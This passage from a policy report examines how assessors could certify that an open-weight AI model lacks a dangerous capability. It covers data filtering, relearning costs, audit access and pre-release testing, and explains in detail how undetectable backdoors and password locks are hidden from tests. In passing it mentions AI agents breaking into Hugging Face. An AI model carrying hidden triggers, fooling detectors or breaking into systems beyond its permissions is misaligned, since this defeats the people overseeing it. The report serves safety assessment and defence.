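The tests differed too. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of specific facts, while several of OpenAI's tests involve identifying what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, which a model can partly work out from general science. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini was also much less controlled, because they are separate products that may differ in many ways, whereas the Deep Ignorance models had the same design and amount of training.

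OpenAI had also screened the gpt-oss data for hazardous material with filters it had built for GPT-4o. The comparison with o4-mini was about the halving, so it doesn't show how well those filters worked. Wallace and colleagues cautiously conclude from the comparison that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. That is plausible if the model already knows most of what the missing half contained, but in that case the halving is no reason to believe that a capability is absent.

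### Biology models that never saw certain viruses

Evo 2 is an open-weight AI model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on some of the excluded data to find out how easily the missing capability would come back.

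How well the model learned the filtered-out material depended on how closely the new training data matched the target. After 50 steps of training on related species in the same genus, the model predicted sequences from a held-out species about as well as the harmless sequences it already knew. That took 0.72 hours on one data-centre chip, or about $2 at the rent assumed earlier. With a whole genus held out, 1,000 steps gave only a partial improvement in one virus family, and 2,000 steps gave no significant improvement in another. Filtering therefore protects better when an attacker can't get data on close relatives of the virus they want.

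They also tested whether the model could predict the effects of mutations. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 28.9 chip-hours, the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak but close to that of a protein model trained without such a filter. Wei and colleagues also found useful signals in the inner layers of Evo 2 before any fine-tuning, so some of the ability the filter was supposed to keep out had developed anyway, presumably from other organisms' sequences.

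The study had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it can't show how much capability the filter removed. To measure this effect, Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered protein models in matching sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering out viral proteins clearly reduced performance on them, especially in the larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed families then restored nearly all of the lost performance. Fine-tuning the largest model was the most expensive, at $47 to $79 for 12 to 20 chip-hours.

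That is at most about 0.4% of the computing used for the original training. Most of the data is public, so it cost next to nothing. Filtering therefore gives a sequence model little protection when anyone can download the data that was left out, and assessors shouldn't credit it unless access to that data is restricted. These studies measured how well the models predict sequences and the effects of mutations, which isn't the same as being able to cause harm.

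### The records an assessor would need

To evaluate a developer's claim that it filtered the training data, an assessor needs to know what the filter targeted, what it removed and what the model was trained on at every stage. The final stage matters as much as the first. So does any training text written by another AI model, because an unfiltered model's answers could reintroduce the missing facts. For a derivative model, the records must also cover everything its maker added. Few developers publish such records, so the assessor will usually need confidential access, and readers of the certificate will have to trust the assessor's account.

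On test documents that included ordinary web pages, the Deep Ignorance term list caught 98.2% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The false alarms removed some harmless biology from the training data, but the missed 1.8% matters more for a certificate. The main training set had about 410 million documents. If one in a thousand was hazardous, the list would have missed roughly 7,400. It may also catch less than 98% in text unlike the test documents, many of which were scientific papers or AI-written variations on them.

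Reading a random sample of the remaining documents is a poor way to find hazardous ones that the filter missed. If an assessor read 3,000 of the 375 million documents left after strong filtering and found nothing hazardous, up to about one in a thousand, or 375,000 documents, could still be hazardous at 95% confidence. A better test is to plant known hazardous documents of many kinds in the data and count how many the filter catches. These positive controls should include forum posts, lecture notes and texts in other languages.

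Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) took this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, because a harmless document may contain one hazardous passage. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology, the most closely related subject they wanted to keep, less than filtering documents did. Their classifier was far from perfect, but a stricter setting made up for some of the errors by removing more text, including more harmless text.

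Good records can improve the estimate an assessor starts from. If the records had justified starting at 10% instead of 30% in the Heron example, the chance of a hidden capability after a negative test would have been 1.2% instead of 4.5%. But the records have to cover the capability in question. None of these filtering experiments tested cyber attacks, where filtering may work less well because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming.

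### Reading a cost from a relearning curve

A relearning curve shows how a model's score rises as someone fine-tunes it on the missing material. Here is one for Plover-27B, an invented model with 27 billion weights whose developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. The certificate requires a score below 50%, and an otherwise identical model trained without the filter scores 60%.

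| Fine-tuning tokens | Plover-27B's score | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | $0 |
| 10 million | 35% | $4 |
| 100 million | 44% | $40 |
| 300 million | 52% | $120 |

The costs come from a standard rule that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. With $N$ weights, $n$ tokens and a chip that does $F$ operations an hour at a rent of $r$, the cost of restoration is

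$$\text{cost} = \text{data} + \frac{6Nn}{F} \times r.$$

Maiwald and colleagues assume a speed of about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour, and the table combines that speed with a rent of $3 an hour. Plover's score crosses 50% between 100 million and 300 million tokens, so the computing costs between $40 and $120. More checkpoints would narrow the range. If the score had still been below 50% at the end, the assessor could only say that reaching 50% with this attack would cost more than $120.

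Plover fails certification unless the data would cost the attacker more than the rest of the budget. Yet its developer could truthfully say that 300 million tokens did not restore the model to the level of its unfiltered twin. The assessor should therefore compare the curve with the certificate's threshold rather than with the twin's performance. The assessment then doesn't need an unfiltered twin, which few developers would pay to train at full size.

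The choice of test can greatly change the result. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to 1 billion weights. They counted a model as restored when it could predict the text of medical papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart. Their largest filtered model met that standard after only 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. *Deep Ignorance* used 3,000 times as many tokens and reported lasting resistance, but it tested models on answering questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers much faster than the facts in them. For a certificate, the curve should show performance on the tasks the certificate covers.

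At regular intervals during the original training, Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model to get worse at medical text. Restoring the model's medical ability then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. At the speed assumed above, one chip could still process that many tokens in less than a minute.

Rathi and Radford report that removing medical tokens from the training data caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in their largest model, meaning that the filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. This figure doesn't measure how hard it is to restore the ability. In their fine-tuning attacks, a model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, and a model with whole-document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

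Computing costs alone will rarely stop a skilled developer from reaching the threshold. With $17,000, they could train Plover on about 42 billion tokens, roughly 140 times as many as the Deep Ignorance attack used. That may be more relevant text than exists. A more useful test is to fine-tune the model on all the relevant material that the certificate allows, at several learning rates, until the score stops rising. If the score levels off well below the threshold, the assessor has good evidence that an attacker with the same data would also fail to reach it.

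### Whether filtering works at frontier scale

The largest language model in these filtering experiments has 6.9 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. OpenAI's comparison involves much larger models, but it tested only partial filtering.

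The trends in smaller models don't settle what would happen in a very large one. Filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models, in both medicine and viral proteins, but findings conflict on how hard the ability is to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a greater share, and think the amount of fine-tuning could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. A very large language model might also work out missing facts from the general biology it is allowed to learn, which a small model can't do.

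As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a relearning curve for a filtered model anywhere near the size of Kimi K3. A developer who wants credit for filtering a model that large will have to let the assessor measure its relearning curve.

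## What no test of the weights can rule out

Even a relearning curve for a model as large as Kimi K3 would cover only the data and training methods that the assessor used. A sceptic can argue from this that nobody can ever certify that a capability is absent, because an assessor can try only finitely many modifications, while a claim of absence covers all of them. One possible modification is to keep training until almost nothing of the original model is left, and any large enough network can learn the task that way. So the claim is false of every large model, whatever the tests found.

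### Whether the argument works

The point about finite testing is weaker than it sounds. Engineers load a bridge in a few places and rely on the theory of structures for the rest. An assessor could do the same with a theory that linked something measurable in the weights to the effort of retraining. Rosati and colleagues define what such a theory would have to provide. An attack-relative certificate gives a minimum number of training steps for one specified attack. A robust certificate gives a minimum for a whole family of attacks, so it can never exceed what the fastest of them needs:

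$$\text{certified steps} \le \min_{a \,\in\, \text{family}} \text{steps}(a).$$

A guarantee can't rest on the amount of information about the hazardous data that remains in the weights, because a step like the one in the attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model can speed up learning without changing that amount. This doesn't rule out guarantees based on other measurements, so for a stated family of attacks the obstacle is the lack of a theory.

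*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) acknowledges that no change to the weights makes recovery impossible, because someone with enough computing power can train a model from scratch. The paper also looked for a method that could remove a capability after an evaluation had flagged it, keep it from returning after retraining, and leave related harmless skills intact. In experiments with harmless stand-ins, no method did all three.

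*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* presents SpecDef, a defence that a developer can use to make ordinary fine-tuning wreck a model instead of teaching it. Applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes under 15 seconds. But the paper also proves that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by adding layers to the model. The number of layers needed grows far more slowly than the strength of the defence, and only about doubles when the developer squares that strength.

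So the sceptic is right that enough effort defeats any defence, but this matters less than it seems to. Let $c(w)$ be the lowest cost at which anyone could get the model $w$ past the threshold, and let $c_0$ be the cost of training an equally dangerous model from nothing. An attacker can always ignore the released weights, so

$$c(w) \le c_0.$$

No certificate can hold against an attacker whose budget exceeds $c_0$, and none needs to, because that attacker could get the capability without the released model. A buyer or regulator needs to know how far $c(w)$ lies below $c_0$. A model can therefore be said to lack a capability only relative to a given budget, and testing can show only that $c(w)$ is no higher than the cost of the cheapest successful attack the testers found.

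### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

So far this report has assumed that the developer is honest, but a dishonest one could hide behaviour on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some models no efficient test would find the hidden behaviour. A test is efficient if its running time grows moderately with the size of the model, which includes any test that people could run in practice.

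In one example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in all the bank's tests. But the company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to alter a few minor digits in any application so that the model approves it. The hidden mechanism is called a backdoor, and the alteration that activates it is called a trigger.

If the bank has only black-box access, the proof covers every kind of model. The company adds a check for a digital signature, which software makers use to show that an update is theirs. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one, so the model can contain the check without containing the key. Nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do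 but hard to reverse.

More testing wouldn't help. If the trigger were a random 128-bit password, trying a billion passwords a second for a hundred years would give about one chance in $10^{20}$ of finding it. A triggered input may differ from an ordinary one by only a few digits, but ordinary sampling would almost never produce it. The upper bound that an assessor calculates from zero successes covers only inputs drawn the way the test inputs were, and the key holder chooses inputs deliberately.

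An assessor of an open-weight model can also read the weights. The assessor might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide there, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor from readers of the weights only in much simpler networks, with a single hidden layer that starts from random numbers. The developer plants this backdoor by tampering only with those numbers.

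For one type of network, this proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as newer encryption methods do. For another, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a small group of people who all know each other, planted in a large random social network. Anyone who sees one triggered input for these simple networks can work out how to trigger the backdoor on any other input, a weakness the signature version doesn't have.

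The signature version of the backdoor can survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can rewrite any network as one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes. They leave open whether backdoors hidden from someone who can read the weights can also survive training.

### How far this reaches language models

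Nobody appears to have extended the guarantee to a language model that people could use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It shows how to hide a backdoor in any neural network from someone who can read the weights, and it describes a version for language models. But it assumes that even honest developers scramble their networks with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that conceals how a program works and is far too inefficient for real models. The paper calls its constructions "purely theoretical". An assessor would also notice the scrambling, since ordinary open-weight models don't have it.

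Results for image models are closer to practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in standard image classifiers, including vision transformers, whose design is related to that of language models. On one common set of images the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and across all the tests three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The paper's proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one with random noise added. An assessor comparing a derivative with its clean parent could therefore see that the weights had changed, but couldn't efficiently tell a backdoor from harmless noise.

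*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks with a fixed random first layer and some other constraints. Even unlimited computing power would hardly help to detect the backdoor in these networks. The paper also criticises the 2022 construction based on lattices. That construction does hide the backdoor, but the key may give its owner no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently fool the model better than the key holder can.

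These proofs mostly concern changing a classifier's answer, which is much simpler than hiding a skill. Suppose the maker of Heron-27B, the invented model used earlier, wanted it to break into networks only for people with a key. Prompts without the key would not reveal the skill, but retraining might. Password-locked models often recovered their hidden skills after retraining on a single demonstration. None of these proofs shows that a lock on a real language model would survive such retraining. A model that standard training could not change at all would itself be suspicious.

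If a lock did survive retraining, the certificate could be true for every attacker without the key but false for Heron's maker, who could unlock the capability at almost no cost. An assessor who did not supervise the training should therefore exclude the maker, and anyone the maker helps, from the attackers the certificate covers. Proof that the maker ran the agreed training on the agreed data would not be enough unless it also covered the random numbers used in training.

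### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that users can sometimes protect themselves against a backdoor without first checking for one. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong, possibly including the one the user cares about. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, such as 7, and has the program calculate 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, then the sum of the two results. The program is never given the original sum, so an error planted there has no effect. All three calculations are right together about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers and takes the majority answer, that answer will be wrong about 1% of the time.

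This works because anyone can turn one sum into other, random-looking sums with the same answer. The researchers prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. Nobody appears to know how to turn a request to write an exploit into random-looking requests with the same answer.

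Another approach is to check each input while the model runs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat this as a game in which the attacker may change the model's answers on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and the change has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power can reliably catch the trigger if

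$$\varepsilon \ll \frac{1}{d},$$

where $d$, the VC dimension, measures how varied the functions are that this type of model can represent. For a realistic defender the news is worse. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient check works for every program of moderate size.

These defences could protect someone who runs a model, such as the bank, but they do little to support a certificate. A check on inputs is not part of the weights, so whoever holds the key can run the file without the check. Some of the 2024 methods produce a clean new model, but only for the simple yes-or-no functions.

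*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a more practical method for removing backdoors by editing a language model's weights. In tests on two model families and six attacks, it weakened the backdoor more than the alternatives did. But the method is for defenders who have information about the trigger, and an assessor looking for an unknown backdoor has none.

### Capability from outside the weights

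A model with no backdoor can still do more with outside information than its weights alone would allow. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* contained little knowledge of hazardous biology but could use such information when an abstract in the prompt supplied it. Casper and colleagues point out that this is especially hard to control with open-weight models, because nobody can monitor what a downloaded model looks up.

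A model that knows nothing about a subject may still search badly, as human novices do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models when they published in March 2026. It would be useful for assessors to run one, giving a filtered model and an unfiltered model the same search tool and tasks.

New tools have a similar effect. The certificate for Heron allows standard security software, so a better hacking program released in January could get the same weights past the threshold without any retraining.

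Other models are harder to deal with. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes an attacker who has both a weaker open-weight model without safeguards and a stronger closed model with them. The rule that the rated model must do the work itself keeps such combinations out of the certificate. That makes the claim testable, but it leaves out something that attackers can easily do. An assessor can report the combination separately, as the difference the rated model makes:

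$$\text{added success} = p(\text{others with the rated model}) - p(\text{others alone}).$$

Suppose several other models together get into 6% of practice networks, and into 14% when Heron does the steps they refuse. Heron adds eight percentage points, although it gets into fewer than 2% by itself. A certificate based only on tests of Heron by itself would be correct but would miss most of the danger.

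Better fine-tuning methods can also appear after the test. O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. By October 2026, Rosati and colleagues had found the preparatory step that takes little compute and removed much of the filtered model's measured advantage in their short attack. Dating the claim keeps the earlier result accurate but doesn't protect anyone from the later attack.

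### The case for certifying effort

Other industries have the same problem and issue certificates anyway. A burglar with enough time can open any safe, so ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) classifies safes by the attack they resist. A TL-30 safe resists tools for 30 minutes, while TRTL classes add cutting torches and TXTL classes add explosives. If the class ends in X6, the rating covers the body of the safe as well as the door. Otherwise it covers only the door and front face, not attacks through the back.

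Safe ratings are as specific as an attack budget. According to *Safe Burglary Ratings Explained*, the TL-30 tools include picks, carbide drills and power saws. Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, says the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe. The 2002 edition of *Title 21 CFR 1301.72*, the US rule on storing controlled drugs, sets a separate figure for each kind of attack, requiring a safe to withstand 10 "man-minutes" of forced entry and 20 "man-hours" of lock manipulation. AI assessors could likewise give one figure for the resources needed to remove refusals and another for those needed to add knowledge.

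Cryptographers also certify how much effort an attack would take. NIST, the US standards agency, defines security strength by the number of operations needed to break a system, so 128 bits means about $2^{128}$ operations. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient, and AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) reproduces NIST's plan to raise the minimum to 128 bits by 2030.

People accept ratings for safes and encryption as honest even though a burglar might have a week and a computer could in theory guess every key. These ratings are useful because the effort required keeps out most attackers. If misusing a model costs a million dollars instead of a hundred, nearly everyone who might have tried it can't afford to. Insisting on absolute proof would also leave buyers with refusal scores, from which they would learn far less about a downloaded model. These are good reasons to issue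 certificates that state an attack budget, but it is less clear that an assessor can support that number as well as a safe tester can support a safe's rating.

### Where the comparison fails

A burglar has to repeat the work for every safe, so opening 10,000 TL-30 safes would take at least 5,000 hours of tool time. But one person can retrain a model and let 10,000 others download it. Publishing a dangerous version of a model is more like finding a flaw in an encryption method, which can affect everyone who uses it, than like guessing one key, which exposes only the messages protected by that key.

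Delaying a burglar also protects a safe because a guard or the police may arrive, sometimes within thirty minutes. Someone retraining a downloaded model works in private, with no alarm to set off, and can take a year.

Cryptographers can add a huge safety margin with little effort. Each extra bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so going from 80 bits to 128 multiplies it by about 280 trillion. Nobody knows how to do the same for model weights. With defences like SpecDef, the attacker has the advantage, because the developer has to square the defence's strength to double what the attacker must add.

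Even cryptographic ratings can be badly wrong. SHA-1, once a standard way to calculate a file's hash, should have taken about $2^{80}$ operations to break. AQtive Guard reports that researchers broke it with about $2^{63}$, using 6,500 years of processor time. At the company's price of half a cent an hour, that is about $285,000, although its page gives half that. The expected $2^{80}$ operations would have cost about $35 billion. Experts had studied SHA-1 closely and its rating was still far too high, so an assessor who has spent a month attacking a new model should be modest about their own rating.

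Users of a weak encryption method can switch to a stronger one. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* notes that 80-bit methods remain acceptable for reading old data but not for protecting new data. But switching doesn't strengthen the protection on files a thief has already copied. Released weights have the same problem, because later safeguards don't change the copies people have already downloaded.

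Attack costs for AI probably also fall faster than the cost of opening a safe, but nobody appears to have published figures that track them over time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research that undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200, and the more recent Kimi K2.5 evaluation cost less than $500. These two prices don't establish a trend because they are for different models. The cheaper attack on *Deep Ignorance*, which came 14 months after that paper, is better evidence because both concern the same weights.

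Because open-weight models are exposed to a wider range of attackers and uses, Tse and colleagues sensibly would treat them as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than closed models. A certifier would therefore need to leave a wide margin between the best score reached in testing and the score that would be dangerous.

### Which limits better methods could remove

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Some of the limits they discuss will remain regardless of future research. Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at most make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". Users can also switch off any safeguard outside the weights, and nobody can recall copies of a model once it is released.

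Other limits come from the present state of testing:

- Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but attacks by other teams have confirmed only several hundred steps.
- Most tests of tamper resistance use fine-tuning. Researchers have hardly studied how these defences hold up against merging, compression or distillation, which trains one model to imitate another.
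- Assessors don't know which attacks are necessary and which are redundant. The patterns that Che and colleagues found in versions of one Llama model are only a start.
- No testing framework covers the full range of modifications, so results from different teams are hard to compare.

Casper and colleagues leave open the more basic question of whether anyone can build enough resistance into a model to create a meaningful barrier. Because the computing is so cheap, the answer may depend on how hard it is to get the training data, which they also consider unsettled. If good data is scarce, a certificate that assumes attackers have limited data could mean a lot. If attackers can easily find or generate it, filtering and unlearning will make an attack only slightly harder.

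Assessors can test more models without waiting for answers. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with any reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

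## Wording, issuing and renewing the rating

After retraining the model and checking the test with positive controls, an assessor has to write a statement that other people will rely on. What the assessor can claim depends on how much they could examine of the model and the company that made it.

### What each level of access can support

| Access | What the assessor can claim | What stays unknown |
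|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How often the version on the developer's service completed the tasks | What a retrained copy can do, and whether the service runs the published file |
| Weights | How well the model did after retraining by public methods within a stated budget | Why the capability was missing, and whether the maker kept a secret way to unlock it |
| Training records | Whether there was good reason to expect the capability to be absent | How quickly the model could learn it |
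| The developer's fine-tuning tools | How well the model does with the best training its own developer can give it | What somebody with a better method could do |

A rater needs at least the weights to issue a certificate that accounts for any retraining. Access to the developer's fine-tuning tools matters most if the certificate is meant to hold against well-funded attackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model completed 130 of the 869 tasks in a test called ExploitGym (15%), with up to six hours per task. GLM-5.2, which has the same base, completed 39 (4.5%) under the same time limit.

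With a threshold of 10% on these tasks, GLM-5.2 would have passed as released. An outside assessor who retrained it on public data might never have got it near 15%. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.2, an assessor with access to the company's practice environments could have measured how much training in them raises the score. A skilled developer with $17,000 doesn't have those environments, so the result would matter much less for a certificate against that attacker.

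Some assessors want access much earlier than this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late to catch some dangers, such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. That is a good argument about what models do inside the company, but the finished weights are the right thing to test for a claim about what people can do with a published file. Earlier access still helps assessors check how the developer filtered the training data and look for signs of a hidden lock.

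### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
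| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in whatever they didn't sample, and secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to weights, training data and internal discussions of safety | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
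| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections as well | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible.

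The example AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation through an online service found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyber attacks. That wording specifies the time and access involved, but not the tasks, threshold or attack budget. The table also shows that AAL-1 auditors can miss capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation, which are the main worry with downloadable weights. An AAL-1 audit therefore can't support a certificate that an open-weight model lacks a capability.

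The levels are meant for auditing whole companies, so they don't fit open-weight models well. Anyone who downloads Heron-27B, the invented model from earlier sections, has full access to its weights, which closed developers would give only to AAL-3 auditors. But the same person may know less about Heron's maker than an AAL-1 auditor would. The assessor should describe their access to the model and to the company separately, because a single level would mislead readers about one of them.

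Open weights make it easier to check that a model is the one that was audited. AAL-2 auditors use statistical signatures to check this for the model a company runs. With an open-weight model, anyone can compare the hash of their download with the hash in the certificate.

Most derivatives will have to inherit a rating or go without one, because auditing each of them would cost too much. Hugging Face gains at least 180 new Qwen derivatives a day, and auditing them all at the lowest AAL-1 estimate would cost $54 million a day.

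### Who should sign

A named lead assessor should sign and take responsibility for the whole statement, including work done by specialists. Brundage and colleagues think that a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company being audited, and that everyone else on the audit should disclose any they hold. They also want audit firms to avoid relying on one client for much of their income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of yearly fees. To charge one client $300,000 and stay within 10%, an assessor needs yearly fees of at least $3 million, which is hard in a field with few potential clients, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

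Even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, like the one DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, the assessor has a reason to please the client because it wants the next contract. Brundage and colleagues want research into other ways of paying assessors, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. Hosting sites, insurers and large buyers could share the cost of assessing open-weight models, since they rely on the results.

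They also propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to supervise them. Until something like this exists, buyers have to judge assessors for themselves. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

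### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has begun to receive employee-like access, and the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

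Payment differs between these arrangements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit takes no fee, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is a less clear case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks its role looks a lot like contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The company reportedly turned OpenAI down, which counts in its favour, but readers of its findings should know about the offer.

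The right to publish matters at least as much as payment. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. The table compares the terms with those for someone who tests a model after its weights are public.

| Assessor | What they can publish | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The results of its risk assessments | Certain sensitive findings |
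| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on released models only | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Anyone testing released weights | Everything | Nothing |

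Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An open-weight model is also internal until its developer releases it, so an assessor bound by the same term who found a dangerous capability before release couldn't warn the public until the weights were out. OpenAI's board safety committee would still get the full findings. A certifier should negotiate the right to publish as soon as the model is released.

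Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the biology filter was off for part of the training, an assessor bound by this rule would need OpenAI's confirmation or the training logs before publishing this. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits an essential part of the agreement.

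Critics say OpenAI gives assessors much less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Even Apollo's staff can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

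These complaints matter less for a capability certificate than for the pilots' subjects, which include whether training rewards misbehaviour and whether OpenAI's monitors would catch it. An assessor testing whether Heron can break into a network needs the weights and some chips much more than access to Slack. But conversations with staff could reveal what was in the training data or which fine-tuning methods worked best.

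A redacted certificate can still be honest if readers know whether the redactions affected its conclusion. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies, that, except where noted, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Every certificate should include a similar statement.

### Testing before the weights are public

Anyone can test a model once its weights are public, but by then it is too late to withhold them. Only a test before release can stop a dangerous model from spreading, and the developer sets the terms of that test.

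Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how a developer can make time for a rating before publishing a model's weights. On 14 August 2026, the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, that Z.ai then opened broader access through its online service, and that it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai employees helped write that account, so it isn't independent. According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

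The published accounts don't mention any retraining by the partners, though two weeks would have been enough for a modest attempt. GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights take up about as much space as Kimi K3's published file, so training an adapter for 12 days would again cost about $17,000. An assessor could rent more chips to try several methods at once. Full fine-tuning over two weeks would take about 150 chips and cost roughly $150,000, well within the budget OpenAI assumed an attacker would have for its own open-weight model.

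The delay seems to have given defenders a head start but little lasting protection. Axios reports that Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 security flaws by the day of the announcement, and during the delay Z.ai's partners could look for more before attackers had the weights. Z.ai also added safeguards, but Anthropic later got past them in most of its simulated tests. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

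Other developers could improve on this by letting the assessor retrain the model, waiting for the result before setting a release date, and letting the assessor publish the tested file's hash before the release. Anyone could then check that the developer had released the same file, and a second assessor with no contract could repeat part of the test once the weights were public.

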